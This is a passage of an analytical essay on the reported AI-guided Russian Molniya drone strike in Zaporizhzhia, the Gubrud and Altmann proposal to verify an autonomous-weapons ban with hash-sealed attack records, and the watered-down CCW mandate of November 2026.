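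Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The software did not select the three people who died, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates might have struck the same wall. Because the drone never reached its supposed target, investigators had to infer its aim from software and the direction of flight.

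### Whose drones, and whose word

Published accounts mostly attribute the software to the drone that killed the civilians. In Meduza's summary, Ukrainian officials describe the unencrypted computer in "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", and experts examined that drone's code. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* also reports that officials recovered the computer from the drone's debris. Tom's Hardware is less specific and reports that unencrypted modules came both from "this attack" and from test drones recovered intact. The attack involved several aircraft, some of which did not explode, so a module from the attack may not be from the fatal drone. Outsiders could not check which drone the software came from, because the wreckage shown to the American reporters belonged to two other drones, and the fatal drone's remains do not appear in the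 newspaper's article.

If the code came from the fatal drone, it is direct evidence about the strike. If it came from another Molniya, applying it to the fatal one is reasonable only if the drones in the group were alike. They may not have been, because Russia was still experimenting with the new version.

Ukraine is at war with Russia and benefits from the story, which draws attention to Russian attacks on civilians and to Western chips in Russian weapons. This doesn't mean that its specialists misread the code. Reporters saw and photographed the modules, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they were Jetson Orins, but this confirms only the hardware. The analysis of the software, which is harder to verify, comes from Ukrainian specialists, and no outside laboratory appears to have published its own.

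Gizmodo reported in August that Russian authorities had not publicly acknowledged the strike. Russian statements about the technology are suggestive but vague. Vedomosti's *Белоусов* (2026) reports that a week before the attack, the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, told military correspondents that Russian drones use AI to navigate and to lock on to targets automatically. Locking on may mean only terminal guidance. On 1 July, Lenta.ru's *Российская «Молния» атаковала цель без пилота* (2026) reported Beskrestnov's claim about the Molniya without a denial or official comment.

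The closest thing to a reply came in September from the state broadcaster RT. Beskrestnov had said that Russia was ahead of Ukraine in drones run by neural networks, and named the V2U and the new Molniya. Скубей (2026), in *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»*, put this claim to Russian experts, who readily agreed that Russia had achieved outstanding results and had long used such technology. They boasted about a capability, as ZALA and Kalashnikov had, but did not describe what happened on 6 July.

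Russia was probably flying Molniya drones over Zaporizhzhia that could pick an object and attack it without anyone's approval. The fatal drone was more likely than not one of them, though this is less certain than the headlines implied. Someone outside both armies might remove most of the doubt by examining that drone's computer.

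## Did the article change the debate over rules, and could such rules be checked?

The Salisbury branch of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, a British peace group, reposted Kallenborn's article on 17 March 2022, two days after the Bulletin published it. Daily Kos quoted it and Drone Wars discussed it. These are the clearest uses of the article itself, and none of the three organizations makes policy.

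WIRED's story on the drone came out within days and probably did more than the Bulletin article to spread the claim. It quoted Kallenborn before any other expert but did not mention the Bulletin. The reporter may well have found him through the article, but could also have reached the same story and expert without it. The photographs and ZALA's advertising were already public, and Kallenborn was already known for commenting on the Libyan case.

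Some of the coverage that followed WIRED's story dropped its caveats. WIRED had described a drone that "boasts the ability" to identify targets with AI. In Futurism's *Is Russia using "killer robots" to neutralize its targets?*, this became drones that "deploy artificial intelligence to identify their targets". Futurism added that outraged experts thought such weapons broke internationally agreed rules, but no expert in WIRED's story had said so, and hardly any such rules existed. Four years later, Al-Monitor (2026) carried a Reuters report that binding international standards specific to these weapons were still "virtually non-existent", although the general laws of war apply to them.

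In April, Kurenkov (2022) wrote in *Kamikaze Drones in Russia's War Against Ukraine Point to Future "Killer Robots"* that there was evidence Russia "may have used" such drones. The wording is close to the Bulletin's headline, but it is too common to show where it came from.

Campaigners made less of the KUB-BLA than one might expect. Peace News' *It’s time to stop the drift towards ‘Killer Robots’* mentions its autonomous use only as "speculation". The main example in Stop Killer Robots' *Loitering munitions with autonomous capabilities used in Ukraine* is the Shahed-136, a long-range attack drone. Saying that it can fly autonomously is a much weaker claim than saying that it chooses its own targets. Even Allen's rebuttal for CSIS responded to WIRED's story, not to the Bulletin article.

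No UN paper or scholarly work is known to cite the article, though a citation in a working paper would be easy to miss. Diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons for eight years before the photographs appeared, and later cases gave them stronger examples. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) and NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) both report on the UN conference of November 2026, and neither mentions the KUB-BLA. The article probably helped make the KUB-BLA briefly famous, but there is no evidence that it changed any government's position.

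### Why a ban is hard to check

Kallenborn had warned in WIRED that it may be difficult to tell when a weapon has acted with full autonomy in a lethal attack. If nobody can tell, a state could sign a ban and secretly ignore it. The US National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, took roughly this view and wrote that "arms control of AI-enabled weapon systems is currently technically unverifiable". Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who has studied disarmament since 1985, quotes that sentence in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) and sets out to answer it. He notes that the commission also wanted the United States to look for technical means of verifying future agreements.

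Verification matters because a state that fears its rivals are cheating has a reason to cheat too. It also matters for ratification in the United States, where a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Verifiability was a major point of contention when the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. Altmann adds that governments that did not want to argue openly against arms control have sometimes claimed, as a pretext, that it could not be verified.

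Some weapons bans work without inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, pointed out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures. But armies probably lose little by giving up those weapons, whereas a drone that can keep attacking when the enemy jams its radio is very useful to them.

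A ban on all armed drones would be fairly easy to verify, because inspectors can see bomb bays and weapon mounts under a wing. Altmann accepts that such a ban is no longer realistic, since around 40 countries own armed drones and will not give them up soon. To verify a ban on autonomous weapons alone, inspectors would have to check the software. Armed forces are unlikely to let foreigners read it, and even if they did, they could load a different version after the inspectors left. Altmann therefore agrees with the commission that nobody can confirm in advance that a weapon is unable to attack autonomously, but he disagrees about what inspectors could establish after an attack.

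### One attack under the Gubrud and Altmann scheme

Under their proposal, a treaty would require a responsible human to control each attack by an uncrewed weapon, with exceptions for some close-in defences against incoming missiles. Each state would record its own attacks and keep the recordings secret at first, giving the treaty organisation only a cryptographic hash of each one.

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Anyone who repeats the calculation on the same file gets the same code, but changing a single bit of the file produces a different one. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the file. A state can therefore give a treaty organisation the hash of a secret video without revealing the video's contents, and the organisation would notice if the state later swapped the video for another.

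Suppose an operator is flying a drone armed with a missile. The operator selects a truck on the screen at 14:02:10 and gives the order to fire at 14:02:25, and the drone launches the missile at 14:02:26.

The control station saves the video the operator saw, footage of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands from just before the selection until shortly after the order, and the identities of the operator and the commander. The drone saves its own record of the launch. The state owns the "black boxes" that hold both recordings.

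The station and the drone also each have a "glass box", so called because anyone can examine its hardware and software. The station's glass box stores the hash of the station's recording with the time of the order, 14:02:25. The station sends this entry to the drone immediately after the attack, and the drone's glass box stores it with its own hash and the launch time, 14:02:26. The order therefore came before the launch, and the drone was in contact with the station.

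Inspectors visit from time to time to check the glass boxes and copy the codes, or they download the codes over a secure link. Anyone who stole their database would get only meaningless strings of characters.

Months later, when the recording no longer has military value, the treaty organisation asks for it. The organisation may have picked this attack at random or because another state raised doubts. It calculates the hash of the file it receives and compares it with the code it already holds. If they match, the state has not altered the recording since sealing it, and the inspectors can watch the operator choose the truck.

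If the drone had picked the truck on its own and the army wanted to hide this, filming an operator that evening would not work. The station's entry would show a time later than the launch, and the drone's glass box would have no entry sent from the station at the time of the attack. The army would have to fake the order during the attack.

### Staged and missing records

Faking an order in real time is harder but may still be possible. A matching hash shows only that a recording is unchanged, not that it is truthful. An army could have someone at the console press a button whenever the software proposed a target, or could tamper with the console to make it issue the command by itself. Gubrud and Altmann conceded that proving a particular person gave a command "is difficult". They suggested making the weapon require physical keys, which the operator and commander would have to guard personally.

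They also wanted the treaty to require commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment. Such a rule would make genuine recordings more useful. If a state's footage showed an operator approving ten targets in ten seconds, it would prove that a human pressed the button but had hardly looked at the targets.

A state might instead leave the glass boxes off some of its drones. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon, but an unregistered drone would leave no code for the treaty organisation to check. The organisation would first have to learn of the attack another way. Altmann suggested collecting witness statements and searching the internet. Like Kallenborn, he also suggested watching for suspicious reaction speeds and swarm sizes.

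Wreckage would help here too, and investigators would need less of it. If they could show that a drone belonged to a treaty member and that the member had no sealed record of the attack, the missing record would itself be a breach, so they would not have to recover the drone's software. But the accused state might answer that shelling had destroyed the control station before the inspectors copied its codes, and sometimes that would be true.

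The scheme is hardest to apply to weapons that destroy themselves when they work as intended, such as the KUB-BLA, the Kargu-2 and the Molniya, because a glass box on such a weapon is unlikely to survive. Altmann proposes that the weapon send its data to the control station before impact, so that the station can calculate and store both hashes. But because one station then produces both halves of the evidence, they are a weaker check on each other. Jamming may also cut the link to a munition with terminal guidance in the last seconds, while it is flying at a target that a person did choose, and its incomplete record could look much like the record of an autonomous attack.

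Altmann admitted that rules for self-destructing weapons still "need to be devised" and that researchers should study cheating systematically. He expected the extra cost to be negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining remotely operated weapons. This is more plausible for large drones that return to base than for cheap ones that an army uses up by the thousand.

He concluded that inspectors could check compliance "with an adequate degree of certainty", although he wrote that the scheme still needed development and testing. This seems plausible for large, reusable drones whose owners accept inspections, but much less convincing for the small munitions at the centre of this dispute. The 2013 paper also assumed that militarily potent autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which would be hard to hide. The Ukrainian quadcopter test and the Molniya's cheap computer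 make that assumption less reliable.

States outside the treaty would not have to provide records. If Russia had not joined, Ukrainian investigators in Zaporizhzhia would still have had to work from the wreckage and the drone's code. Members could at least clear themselves of false accusations. Turkey, for example, could have supported its denial about the Kargu-2 in Libya with sealed records of the flights, if the scheme can be made to work for that kind of weapon. Altmann suggested that states could start recording attacks voluntarily before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. He thought the main obstacle was a lack of political will.

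### Verification in the draft rules

A UN advisory board on disarmament saw a diagram of the scheme in 2014. Ten years later, Altmann found it striking that verifiability was not yet prominent in the debate over a ban. The drafts from Geneva suggest that little had changed by the end of 2025.

In 2023 the CCW's members asked a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An "instrument" can be a treaty or something weaker, so states that disagreed about which they wanted could accept the word.

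The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' December working draft, covers weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set the target's parameters, so a drone like the Molniya, with its list of object types, would fall under the draft. So would a KUB-BLA that could search for a match to a general picture of a howitzer, even if soldiers flew it only to fixed coordinates, because the definition depends on what the weapon can do.

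But the draft would not ban all such weapons. *CCW/MSP/2025/WP.5* (2025), a working paper from the same period, describes a "two-tier" approach that prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts others. States could not use a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. For other autonomous weapons, they should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

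The Gubrud and Altmann recordings show whether a person chose the target, but under the draft a weapon may lawfully choose its own. Inspectors would therefore need to know what limits the crew had set and whether the weapon stayed within them. A state could seal its mission settings with a hash, just as it could seal a video, so the method might still work.

However, the December draft includes no treaty organisation, inspections or duty to disclose records. The closest provision directs states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents that may have violated the laws of war. Under that rule, Russia would itself investigate the strike on Zaporizhzhia.

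Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that participants in a January meeting noticed that agreed language on traceability had disappeared from the draft. Traceability means being able to reconstruct how a system came to act as it did, so losing it made the text weaker on verification. The experts met twice more in 2026, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists side events at those sessions on procurement, humanitarian law, investors and other subjects, but none on verification.

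### The November 2026 compromise

Pressure for a treaty grew before the CCW's Review Conference in November. In August the UN and the Red Cross warned that the risks from autonomous weapons had intensified. The Red Cross wanted states to draft binding rules within a year, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. By September more than 70 states considered the experts' draft a sufficient basis for negotiating, up from 42 a year earlier.

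The experts' chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting that they had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch criticized the report for not fully reflecting the progress made, but considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch those negotiations. Midway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The CCW has 128 members, but it decides by consensus, so one objection can defeat any majority.

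Russia and the United States both objected. According to Al-Monitor, they held that existing law is enough. On the conference's opening day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that both looked set to resist negotiations on binding rules. That same day, Russia delayed the conference by objecting to its agenda, and the United States then proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines.

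*'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Politico report in which two EU diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel were also resisting binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, and he openly criticises both powers. At about two in the morning, the draft on screen still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. The conference president,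 Julien Thoni, confirmed in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) that some countries had rejected "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate".

The experts now have until 2028 to develop an instrument, which may or may not be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" while admitting that one could also view it pessimistically. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

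Published accounts of the conference describe arguments over the agenda, the deadline and the instrument's legal force, but none over inspections or sealed records. Russia and the United States were resisting any binding rules, so a better way to check compliance would probably not have changed the result. The experts could still propose a verification system before 2028, but either country could veto it. Løvold argues that states that want a treaty must now pursue one outside the CCW. That treaty could require sealed records, but Russia would be unlikely to sign it, and inspectors would still be unable to examine the drones Russia flies over Ukraine.
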